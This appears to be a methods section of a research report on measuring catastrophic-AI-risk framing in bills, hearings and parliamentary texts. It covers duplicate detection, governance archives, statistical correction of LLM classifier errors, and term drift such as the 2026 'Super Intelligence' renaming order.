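J is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items across both. Saeri and colleagues used it to compare coders' labels. C is containment, the share of the smaller set's items that also appear in the larger set. Suppose a 500-word bill has 496 different five-word sequences. A new version with one word changed in the middle keeps 491 of them, so J is 491 ÷ 501, or 0.98. If a committee instead copies the original bill into a defence act with 100,000 different sequences, J is only 496 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.005, and the two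 look unrelated. C is 1, because all of the bill's sequences appear in the act.

Stock phrases cause false matches. The website wtfvote.us gives the AGI committee bill a 42% match with a bill on fentanyl trafficking and a 35% match with one on security cooperation with Guyana. The likely reason is that all three titles begin by requiring the Secretary of Defense to do something. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving each sequence a weight of

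w = ln(N ÷ d)

where N is the number of bills and d is the number that contain the sequence. Among 1,000 bills, a sequence found in 400 gets a weight of 0.9, and one found in only two gets 6.2.

Whether to merge the duplicates depends on the claim. A count of distinct proposals should include each group of matching bills once, while a measure of support should keep every bill and count the sponsors, since a companion bill means that members of both chambers sponsored the idea. Comparisons between countries need the same care, because a worldwide rise in such bills could partly reflect the activity of one organisation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

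### Introduced bills and enacted laws

Introduced bills show what individual lawmakers want to propose or publicise, since a single member can introduce one. Enacted laws show what enough of their colleagues would accept. Sobel's bill counts towards the number of UK bills on catastrophic risk, but it will probably never become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day of the bill's introduction, that the government wouldn't support it.

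Laws also lag behind the worries that produced them. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that some US measures took over a year to pass, and one took 664 days, so a chart of enacted laws might show a jump in concern nearly two years late. A bill's text can also change before it passes, so researchers should code the final version from scratch rather than reuse the labels from the introduced version.

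### The AGORA archive

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) offers both texts and labels. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how a team at CSET and Purdue University collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. A rule on algorithmic decisions can qualify even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". The archive excludes older general laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but includes guidance on applying that act to discriminatory AI. The team divides huge laws that are mostly about other subjects, such as the annual defence authorisation act, into sections and keeps those that deal with AI.

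One annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply and areas of application. A second annotator then reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first.

AGORA is a good source for studying what laws do about AI, but it is poorly suited to measuring which risks they cite. Screeners exclude documents that mention AI only in findings, and annotators code only the operative text, so Hinton's warning in the moratorium bill would not affect its codes. The harm codes are also broad. "Harm to physical health/safety" includes death, and Arnold and colleagues illustrate it with a performance test for a device that detects gut lesions. A provision to prevent a pandemic could get the same code.

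To test reliability, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Arnold and colleagues report 91.4 for one measure of agreement, Guilford's g, and 0.83 for another, Gwet's AC1. These labels appear to be wrong. For a yes-or-no code,

g = 2 × p₀ − 1

where p₀ is the share of documents on which the coders agree. If 91.4 is simply the percentage agreement, g is 0.83. The lowest scores fit the same pattern: agreement on 15 of 21 documents is 71.4%, which gives a g of 0.43, and those are exactly the lowest values in the paper. The 0.83 is then a rather generous figure, because g makes no allowance for how rare a code is. The two imaginary coders who agreed on 98.4% of passages, and had a kappa of only 0.59, would get a g of 0.97.

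### The MIT–CSET mapping

AGORA's annotators can't keep up with the flow of new documents, and other researchers have turned to an LLM to label them. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues from MIT's AI Risk Initiative and CSET describe a pilot that applies a different set of labels, including 24 types of AI risk. They compared five LLMs with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 AGORA documents.

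A test set of six documents is very small. About 1 in 18 of the US federal documents that Hung and colleagues later examined mentions AI pursuing its own goals. A random sample of six from that collection would include no such mention 71% of the time, and the test could not then measure how well a model recognises one.

CSET reports that the most covered risks in the pilot were governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

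In April 2026, the team expanded the work in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 documents and adds labels for legislative status, the stage of an AI system's life and the type of system. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team also replaced a five-point coverage scale with three levels and rewrote the prompts to curb overconfident scores. The levels are none, minimal (a brief mention with no specific measures) and good (explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph).

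Over-attribution occurs when the model labels a document as covering a risk that the document barely discusses. It is a particular concern for "governance failure" because almost any AI law sets up some form of governance, and a model relying on the category's name could apply the label to all of them. The scoring rules now require the document to describe how governance might fail. Governance failure was the most covered risk in the pilot, but over-attribution may have inflated its ranking.

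The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which displays the project's results from a snapshot taken on 23 March 2026, calls the patterns indicative. Most of the documents are American. A systematic validation study is still under way, and in the meantime the team relies on spot-checks to find misclassified documents.

Hung and colleagues have already built on these labels. They took 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 and compared their coverage with 272 experts' views of which sectors are most vulnerable. Here are some of their counts by risk:

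| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | With good coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Interacting AI systems | 9 | 1% | 1 |

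For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it give it good coverage. Federal texts evidently name risks more often than they specify how to address them.

None of these categories matches catastrophic risk as defined here. "AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest to loss of control, but only 38 documents mention it. "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" can include both a bank hack and an engineered pandemic. The three most relevant rows (dangerous capabilities, weapons and AI's own goals) add up to 273, but one document can appear in all three, so they cover between 123 and 273 documents, or 18% to 40% of the total. Even these rows include many lesser harms. The labels are better used as a filter, since a researcher would have at most 273 documents to read and could apply the part-by-part rule to each.

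The 684 documents also mix proposals with enacted laws, which is why Hung and colleagues describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention". A section of a defence act and a complete bill each count as one document, so a single large act can add many documents.

### State bills and the Denver tracker

US state legislatures produce too many AI bills to code in this detail. *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* introduces a tracker from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) that uses keyword patterns to sort state bills into two tiers. "Core AI" bills have AI as their main subject, and "Adjacent AI" bills mention it as a tool within another field, such as healthcare or criminal justice. The tracker found 64 core bills in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025.

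Core bills may concern deepfakes, school chatbots or human extinction, so the split between "Core" and "Adjacent" bills doesn't measure risk framing. A search for catastrophic risk should cover both tiers, because a biosecurity bill with one clause on AI-designed pathogens would probably be coded "Adjacent".

CAID checked the tracker against a list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures and reports that the tracker captures all the bills that appear in both sources. That would be true of any tracker, however many bills it missed. To estimate recall, CAID would have to calculate what share of the relevant bills on the Conference's full list the tracker contains. If the list had 5,000 relevant bills and the tracker held 3,500 of them, recall would be 70%, but the check as CAID describes it would still find no missing bills.

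## Classification errors and how to correct for them

Every automated count of passages about catastrophic risk wrongly includes some and misses others. Researchers who know how often each error occurs can correct the total without finding the individual errors. This correction matters most for rare categories such as catastrophic risk.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 passages in a corpus of 10,000 (1%) are invocations, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. It flags 90 of the invocations and 297 of the other 9,900 passages, for a total of 387, or 3.87% of the corpus. Its precision is 90 ÷ 387, or about 23%. The classifier labels about 97% of passages correctly, but the share it flags is almost four times the true prevalence.

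With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formulas are

flagged share = r × π + f × (1 − π)

precision = r × π ÷ flagged share

The same classifier would give the right total for a category that made up 23% of passages, because it would then produce as many false flags as misses. It would overcount a rarer category and undercount a more common one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for LLMs that grade answers.

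False flags also make changes look smaller than they are. If the true share of invocations doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged share would rise only from 3.87% to 4.74%, an increase of 22%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first formula for π gives

π = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f) = (0.0387 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01

which is the true 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where rare diseases cause the same problem.

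The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. If f were 2%, the same 387 flags would imply a prevalence of 2.1%. If it were 4%, they would imply −0.2%, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) say in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative result can mean the error rates don't fit the corpus. With a rare category, it can also happen by chance.

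Researchers have to estimate r and f from hand-labelled passages, and the interval around π should include that uncertainty. With p for the flagged share, n passages in the corpus, m₁ labelled invocations and m₀ labelled non-invocations,

Var(π) = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + π² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (r − f)²

If the team estimated its error rates from 100 invocations and 1,000 non-invocations in older hearings, the 95% interval would run from below zero to 2.3%. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the interval would run from 0.6% to 1.4%. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, so labelling more non-invocations would narrow the interval far more than labelling more invocations.

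Medical surveys also show how much uncertainty correction can add. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Their corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error is that large mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), the interval around a raw prevalence of 1.5% in a COVID-19 antibody survey widens from 1.1% to 2.0% without correction to 0.2% to 3.5% when it allows for uncertain error rates.

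Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero. That's harmless for a single figure, but a team that did it every year would get an average that was too high, because it would raise the lowest underestimates to zero and leave the overestimates unchanged. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) shows this bias in simulations where prevalence is 5% or less and the false-positive rate is at least 5%.

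One advantage of the correction is that it works even when invocations are much more common in the gold sample than in the corpus, provided that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both. Lee and colleagues varied the prevalence in the gold sample from 25% to 75% while holding it at 50% in the target data. Of the five estimators they compared, only this one remained unbiased.

But a gold sample full of difficult passages usually has a higher false-positive rate than the corpus. In the 3,000-message benchmark that Zu used to check labels of political content, the model wrongly flagged 20.7% of the non-political messages. That rate can't apply to the whole corpus, because only 3.3% of conversations in the largest dataset contained a flagged message. Using it in the correction formula would give a negative prevalence. The benchmark was a stratified sample, so it presumably had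 far more borderline messages.

### How errors add up across a hearing

Under the any-passage rule, a hearing of N passages with no invocations gets at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

If a hearing has 400 passages and the false-positive rate is only 0.5%, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. A researcher who counts a hearing as discussing catastrophe whenever at least one passage is flagged would therefore wrongly count nearly nine in ten of the hearings that never discussed it.

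That figure would fall to 5% only if the classifier falsely flagged no more than one in about 7,800 non-invocations. To confirm that error rate, people would have to check more than 23,000 non-invocations without finding a false flag, because by a standard rule of thumb, finding no errors in n passages rules out an error rate above roughly 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence.

A stricter rule helps:

| Flagged passages required | Share of 400-passage hearings with no invocations that qualify |
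| --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 5% |

A minimum count also excludes real cases. With a minimum of five flagged passages and a recall of 90%, a hearing with three real invocations would qualify only about half the time, and only when at least two false positives brought its count up to five.

These figures assume that errors are independent, so one false flag in a hearing doesn't make another more likely. But errors probably cluster, because a hearing on nuclear weapons or pandemics gives the classifier many chances to make the same mistake. If the classifier still made two false flags per hearing on average, but all of them fell in a tenth of the hearings, at 20 each, the any-passage rule would mislabel 10% of hearings instead of 87%. The five-passage rule would also mislabel about 10%, twice the figure in the table.

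Longer texts also have more chances to be flagged. Zu counted a conversation as political if any message in it was, and found that in one dataset the political share rose from 2.6% of single-message conversations to 12.4% of those with eleven or more user messages. Zu attributes this to people bringing up politics while working through a problem. That may be right, but a false-positive rate of 1% per message would by itself flag 1% of single-message conversations and 10.5% of eleven-message ones. A chart showing more alarm in longer hearings could likewise reflect false positives.

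With only about two false flags per hearing, reading the flagged passages and discarding the mistakes is usually better than raising the threshold.

### Designing the gold sample

In a simple random sample, every passage has the same chance of selection, and the share that people label as invocations is an estimate of prevalence. For a share p and a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is

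n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

For the classifier in the first example, that gives:

| Quantity | Margin | What people must label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence, 1% | ±0.5 points | About 1,520 random passages |
| Precision, 23% | ±5 points | About 275 flagged passages |
| False-positive rate, 3% | ±0.5 points | About 4,470 non-invocations |
| Recall, 90% | ±5 points | About 140 invocations |

Recall looks cheap until one has to find the 140 invocations, which would take about 14,000 random passages.

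The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. If a team takes ten passages from each hearing and labels within a hearing have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 530 independent ones. Two passages from each of 500 hearings would be equivalent to about 910. When calculating intervals, the team should resample whole hearings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does something similar for peer reviews: in each of 10,000 rounds, it redraws 82 papers with everything belonging to them, redraws the error rates, and reapplies the Rogan-Gladen formula.

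A stratified sample makes better use of annotators' time. Because flagged passages contain most of the invocations, the team samples them at a higher rate than other passages, as it does with keyword matches, and records both rates.

Labeling only the flagged passages measures precision but not recall, because every missed invocation is among the unflagged passages. Suppose the team reads all 387 flagged passages and finds 90 invocations, then reads 600 of the 9,613 unflagged passages and finds none. The classifier seems to have perfect recall, but by the 3 ÷ n rule, up to 0.5% of the unflagged passages could be invocations. That would mean 48 missed invocations and a recall of 65%. With the ten misses in this example, a sample of 600 would contain none of them slightly more than half the time.

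### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, combine predicted and human labels in a way that doesn't require the predictions to be good. Every passage gets a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (S ÷ s) × (human label − predicted label)

Here s is the passage's chance of selection for the gold sample, and S is 1 if it was selected and 0 if not. A passage that nobody selected keeps its predicted label. Five invented passages show what happens to the rest:

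| Passage | Predicted label | Chance of selection | Human label | Corrected label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.80 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 1 in 2 | Not selected | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = −0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.05 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.45 |
| E | 0.05 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.05 + 10 × 0.95 = 9.55 |

Passage E's corrected label is as large as 9.55 because E also represents about nine similar passages that nobody read. The number makes no sense as a description of E alone. Corrected labels are useful only in averages, totals and regressions.

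The method works because S equals 1 with probability s, so S ÷ s averages exactly 1 over all the samples the team might have drawn. The average corrected label is therefore

predicted label + 1 × (human label − predicted label) = human label

and the prediction cancels out, however bad it was. Passage E gets 9.55 one time in ten and 0.05 the other nine times, which averages 1.

For the whole corpus, let the predicted label be 1 for flagged passages and 0 for the rest. The team reads 129 of the 387 flagged passages (1 in 3) and finds 30 invocations, then reads 961 of the 9,613 unflagged ones (about 1 in 10) and finds one. The corrected totals are

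flagged: 387 + 3 × (30 − 129) = 90

unflagged: 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10

Together that makes 100 invocations, or 1%. Here is how the precision compares with other uses of roughly 1,100 human labels:

| Use of the labels | Margin around 1% |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate error rates for the Rogan-Gladen formula | ±1.3 points |
| Label a simple random sample and ignore the classifier | ±0.6 points |
| Sample flagged and unflagged passages separately, then correct | ±0.3 points |

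For something this rare, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse than not using the classifier. The last row is only approximate because the unflagged part depends on a single passage. Since every passage in a group has the same prediction, the classifier helps in this example only by showing people where to look. Scores that varied within the groups could narrow the margin further.

The predicted label can also come from a small model trained on the gold sample to predict human labels from the LLM's answer and other information. Egami and colleagues split the passages into five groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other four, so that a passage's human label doesn't influence its own prediction.

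The guarantee holds only if the team knows every passage's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. A gold sample made up only of keyword matches fails the second condition because passages without the keywords could never have been selected. A sample drawn before some transcripts were published fails it too, because it could not have included passages from those transcripts.

In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also tested their correction method on 10,000 congressional bills, using GPT-3's labels to study which legislators introduce bills on the economy. When economic bills made up a tenth of the sample, GPT-3 was 90% accurate, no better than always answering "no". Only the corrected estimates and those based on human labels alone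 had intervals that contained the true value about as often as claimed. In a version with equal numbers of economic and other bills, the correction reduced the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone, and by 31% when the prompt included five examples.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reaches much the same place from another direction. It uses the gold sample to measure how far the predictions bias the result, a quantity it calls the rectifier. For a simple average,

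estimate = average prediction in the corpus + average of (human label − prediction) in the gold sample

In the running example, the average prediction is 3.87%. A random gold sample of 1,000 passages would typically contain one missed invocation and about 30 false flags. The correction is then −2.9 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to about 1%. When every passage has the same chance of selection, design-based supervised learning gives essentially the same estimate. Its formula also allows unequal chances of selection, which work better for a rare category.

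Relying fully on bad predictions can increase an estimate's variance, and here would make it about three times that of using the human labels alone. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes an extension with a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. The best weight for this classifier is about 0.23, which makes the variance 20% lower than with human labels alone. This weight is almost exactly the classifier's precision, so it is sensible to treat each flag as about a quarter of an invocation.

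### Errors related to party or year

Many researchers want to know who talks about catastrophic risk more than how much such talk there is. If the classifier has the same error rates for every group, the comparison is still mostly accurate. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, a true gap of one percentage point between the parties appears as 0.87 points.

Classification errors that differ by party can create a false gap between parties. Suppose 2% of each party's passages are invocations and recall is 90% for both, but the false-positive rate is 1% for one party and 3% for the other, whose members often call China an existential threat. The classifier flags 2.8% of the first party's passages and 4.7% of the second's. A larger corpus would only make this false gap more statistically significant. Likewise, a false-positive rate that rises each year would create a false trend.

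Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out when researchers can use LLM labels as they are. A model is safe for every possible research question only if it reproduces the human labels on every text, which no current model does. For a particular regression with the label as the outcome, errors do no harm if they are unrelated to the explanatory variables. Otherwise,

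coefficient from LLM labels = true coefficient + λ

where λ is the coefficient from a regression of the errors (LLM label minus human label) on the same variables. The remedy is to estimate λ on a random gold sample and subtract it. (The paper's equation has a plus sign, but its text correctly says to subtract.) In the invented example, λ is 1.96 points, the whole of the apparent gap.

Ludwig and colleagues used four LLMs, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, with various prompts to label 10,000 congressional bills that trained people had already sorted by policy topic. The choice of model and prompt could change the sign of an estimate. For bills on government operations, the estimated effect of having a Democratic sponsor ranged from −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points across the middle 90% of combinations of model and prompt.

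They then repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them and compared the estimates with the known answer. Without correction, the 95% intervals contained the right answer a median of 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and less than 40% of the time for the worst combinations. With correction, the median was about 93% for all four models. The corrected estimates were also always more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

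Those sample sizes won't be large enough for catastrophic risk. The topics in the test each covered 13% to 28% of the bills. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 250 passages would contain two or three invocations of catastrophic risk on average, and one sample in 12 would contain none. A comparison between parties would therefore need the stratified design and many more labels.

The LLMs' training data also included some of the bills. Given the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, GPT-4o completed 344 word for word. A random gold sample from the same corpus accounts for this problem because it measures the model's errors both on texts that were in its training data and on texts that weren't.

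### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often imperfect labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 LLMs redo 37 labelling tasks from published research, using several prompts for each task. They then used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

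The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, and some models exceeded 65% on framing tasks. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Prompt wording explained very little of the overall risk, but it gave researchers a lot of room to choose their result. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68% of true differences, at least one combination reversed the direction.

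The 31% figure doesn't mean that a third of published findings are wrong, because it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. Drawing conclusions at random would give an error rate of about 62%. The figure also counts it as an error when a result moves from just below the usual significance threshold to just above it, although the human labels are hardly decisive in such cases. GPT-4o was the best model tested, so current models probably do better. But researchers can still choose a model and prompt that give a convenient result, which is another reason to fix both in advance and report every combination tried.

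Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about corrections than Ludwig and colleagues are. They found that design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false discoveries, but missed many more true differences than an uncorrected mix of human and LLM labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used an LLM. The two papers' findings are compatible because the benefit of adding LLM labels depends on how accurate they are for the category being measured. In the running example, relying fully on the flags makes the estimate worse, but using them only to guide the sampling improves it.

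### When people disagree about the labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, although people disagree about what counts as an invocation and some of their labels are mistakes. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to errors in these labels. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, much as Kubli did in the European Parliament test, so their error rates don't cover the most contested cases.

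Simple mistakes by coders distort a rare category just as a classifier's do. If coders catch 90% of invocations and wrongly label 0.5% of the other passages, they will report a true prevalence of 1% as 1.4%, and the corrections will reproduce that error. Having a second person check every passage labelled as an invocation removes most of this error and takes little work, because few passages get that label.

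Real disagreement about meaning is harder to correct for. Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers to measure the concept on a small sample using a method they trust, even an expensive one. If no such method exists, a researcher could define the concept as whatever a particular model outputs, but Ludwig and colleagues object that the results would then change with every new model, and that people care about the concept, not the model's answers. They are right, but human labels don't resolve the disagreement either, because a corrected estimate only gives the share of passages that the study's coders would label as invocations under its codebook.

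Researchers can show how much this matters by running the correction twice, once counting disputed passages as invocations and once leaving them out. Suppose the coders in the earlier example disagreed about 9 of the 30 invocations they found among the flagged passages, perhaps because the speakers, like Nathaniel Moran, mentioned losing control of AI without saying what would follow. Leaving out those 9 lowers the estimate from 100 invocations to 3 × 21 + 10, or 73. Labelling more passages would reduce the sampling error in both estimates, but the gap between them would remain until the researchers settled on a codebook rule for statements like Moran's.

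## Comparing years, parties and parliaments

Most published claims about AI risk talk are that it is rising, that one party does more of it, or that one parliament does more of it than the rest. All of these claims compare counts. A comparison can still be valid if the method is fairly inaccurate, as long as it is equally inaccurate for everything being compared. Otherwise, a difference in error rates can be mistaken for a difference in how much legislators talk about AI risk.

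Suppose hearings contain 1,000 invocations in each of two years. A dictionary with no false matches finds 80% of them in the first year but only 50% in the second, because speakers have moved on to other words. The count falls from 800 to 500, or by 37.5%, although nobody is talking about catastrophe any less. Real talk would have to rise by 60% just to keep the count level. The correction is

true number = matches × precision ÷ recall

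which gives 1,000 for both years, but only if the team measured recall separately for each. A single recall of 65%, measured on a gold sample that mixes the two years, would turn the counts into 1,231 and 769 and leave the false fall of 37.5% exactly as it was.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Term drift, a change in what a word means or who uses it, is a common reason accuracy differs between years. It's usually gradual, but the US government caused a sudden change in 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's central sentence, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the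 old terms.

The order covers the same technology as before because it borrows the existing legal definition of AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes that definition as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spam filter would seem to qualify. In the technology industry, by contrast, "superintelligence" typically means an intellect beyond human abilities.

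Here is what the order could do to a search for the word in hearing transcripts, with invented numbers for two equal periods:

| | Before the order | After the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker means AI beyond human ability and warns of catastrophe | 24 | 24 |
| Speaker means AI beyond human ability, no such warning | 16 | 16 |
| Official means AI in general | 0 | 360 |
| All matches | 40 | 400 |
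| Share of matches that are invocations | 60% | 6% |

A chart of the matches would show a tenfold rise in talk of superintelligence, and the number of warnings hasn't changed.

Searches for "AI" can also miss relevant text. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov page on 2 October. By 29 October, the page was titled "SI.gov" and did not use "AI" at all. A corpus selected using the old terms would omit testimony from an official who made the same change.

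Spelling won't reliably separate the two senses. The order uses two capitalised words where the industry usually writes one, but they sound the same in a hearing, and whoever prepares the transcript chooses the spelling. Splitting the data at 29 September won't separate the senses either. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, already explained the president's new term six days before the order, and agencies were still mixing it with "AI" months later. Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The White House's fact sheet also applied the new name retroactively to a policy framework from March 2026.

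The order binds only the executive branch and doesn't change existing statutes or earlier documents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on X that Congress wouldn't say "SI" except for models at or near real superintelligence. He may be wrong about his Republican colleagues, since Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy". If the parties do split over the word, counting it will make a difference in vocabulary look like a difference in concern about superintelligence.

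Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". If Congress adopted one, the term would appear in ordinary bills about government software as well as in the Sanders and Casar ban, which uses it in the older sense.

One workable fix is to treat the word differently when selecting passages about AI and when measuring risk. To select passages, researchers should add "Super Intelligence" and "SI" to the search terms, checking the context of "SI" to exclude references to the international system of units. In the risk dictionary, they should count the word only if the same speaking turn also mentions a grave harm or a loss of control. Both rules should apply to every year. Researchers should then read a sample of matches from before and after the change to estimate the share that are correct.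 In the invented example, multiplying the number of matches by that share gives 24 in both periods (40 × 0.60 and 400 × 0.06).

Prompts for LLM coders need the same warning, because training data that ends before September 2026 contains only the older sense of the term. They should explain that officials now use it for AI in general and that the word alone is not evidence of catastrophic risk framing. Researchers still have time to prepare, since committees take months to publish transcripts. The change will probably appear first in officials' written statements.

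### What "AI safety" means

The meaning of "AI safety" has drifted more slowly. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists two California bills, dated two weeks apart, that both refer to "safety protocols". SB 53 makes developers of large models disclose theirs and is largely about catastrophic risk. SB 243 requires them for companion chatbots whose users talk about suicide, and is about protecting vulnerable users, many of them children. A senator who calls for "AI safety" at a hearing on a teenager's death almost certainly means child protection, and such hearings could account for the entire rise in a count of the phrase.

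Changes to official names have lowered the count of the word "safety". The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name that June, so mentioning either body by its new name no longer adds to the count. Researchers can remove institutions' names before counting, then label a sample of the remaining uses from each year by sense (catastrophe, child protection or something else) and report the senses separately.

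### Transcripts, written questions and translations

Differences in transcription also affect comparisons between parliaments. A witness in Washington who says "extinction, and I mean extinction, literal extinction" adds three to the count for that word, because the transcript is close to verbatim. Hansard's reporters remove repetitions, so the same sentence in Westminster might add one. Counting the share of speaking turns with at least one match avoids most of this problem, although one speech can be split into several turns when an MP gives way to interruptions.

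Written questions should be counted separately from debates. The House of Commons expects a question to seek information or press for action, which leaves little room to argue that a risk is real, and one MP can submit dozens. A parliament will look more interested in AI if its dataset includes written questions than if it contains only speeches. Even two sets of written texts may not be comparable. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) uses written statements from the UK and motions from Sweden. British written statements normally come from ministers, while Swedish motions are proposals by members, so comparing their content would partly mean comparing a government with backbenchers.

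Translation can distort counts of the words used to measure risk framing. German "Sicherheit" and Swedish "säkerhet" each mean both "safety" and "security", so the translator's choice of word can determine whether a speech in Berlin or Stockholm is counted as being about AI safety. "Existenzangst" looks like "existential dread", but Germans often use it for the fear of losing one's livelihood. A literal translation would cause a speech about unemployment to be counted as one about existential risk.

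Researchers using a partly machine-translated corpus, such as the European Parliament debates, need to measure recall and precision separately for each original language, using labels that bilingual coders assign to the untranslated speeches. Suppose 2% of speeches in every language invoke catastrophic risk, and a method with no false positives finds 80% of those in English but only 60% of those in translation. It will report rates of 1.6% and 1.2%, so English speakers will appear to invoke catastrophic risk a third more often than everyone else.

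### Who was invited to speak

Risk talk in hearings can also rise or fall because committees invited different people. The witness shares in this table are Stanford HAI's, for the 115th Congress (2017–2018) and the 119th, which began in 2025. The shares who warn of catastrophe are invented:

| Witness type | Share of witnesses, 115th | Share of witnesses, 119th | Share who warn, 115th | Share who warn, 119th |
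| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academia | 26% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Industry | 13% | 37% | 20% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 26% | 38% | 50% | 45% |
| All witnesses | 100% | 100% | 25.2% | 27.7% |

Warnings became more common overall, mainly because government officials, who rarely warn in this example, made up a much smaller share of the witnesses. No type of witness became more likely to warn, and two became less likely.

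Reweighting shows what would have happened with the old mix. The researcher multiplies each type's newer rate by its older share and adds up the results:

0.26 × 30% + 0.13 × 15% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.26 × 45% = 23.2%

The share who warn fell from 25.2% to 23.2% with the older mix held constant, and from 31.4% to 27.7% with the newer mix held constant. Because the size of the fall depends on the mix, a paper should state which one it used.

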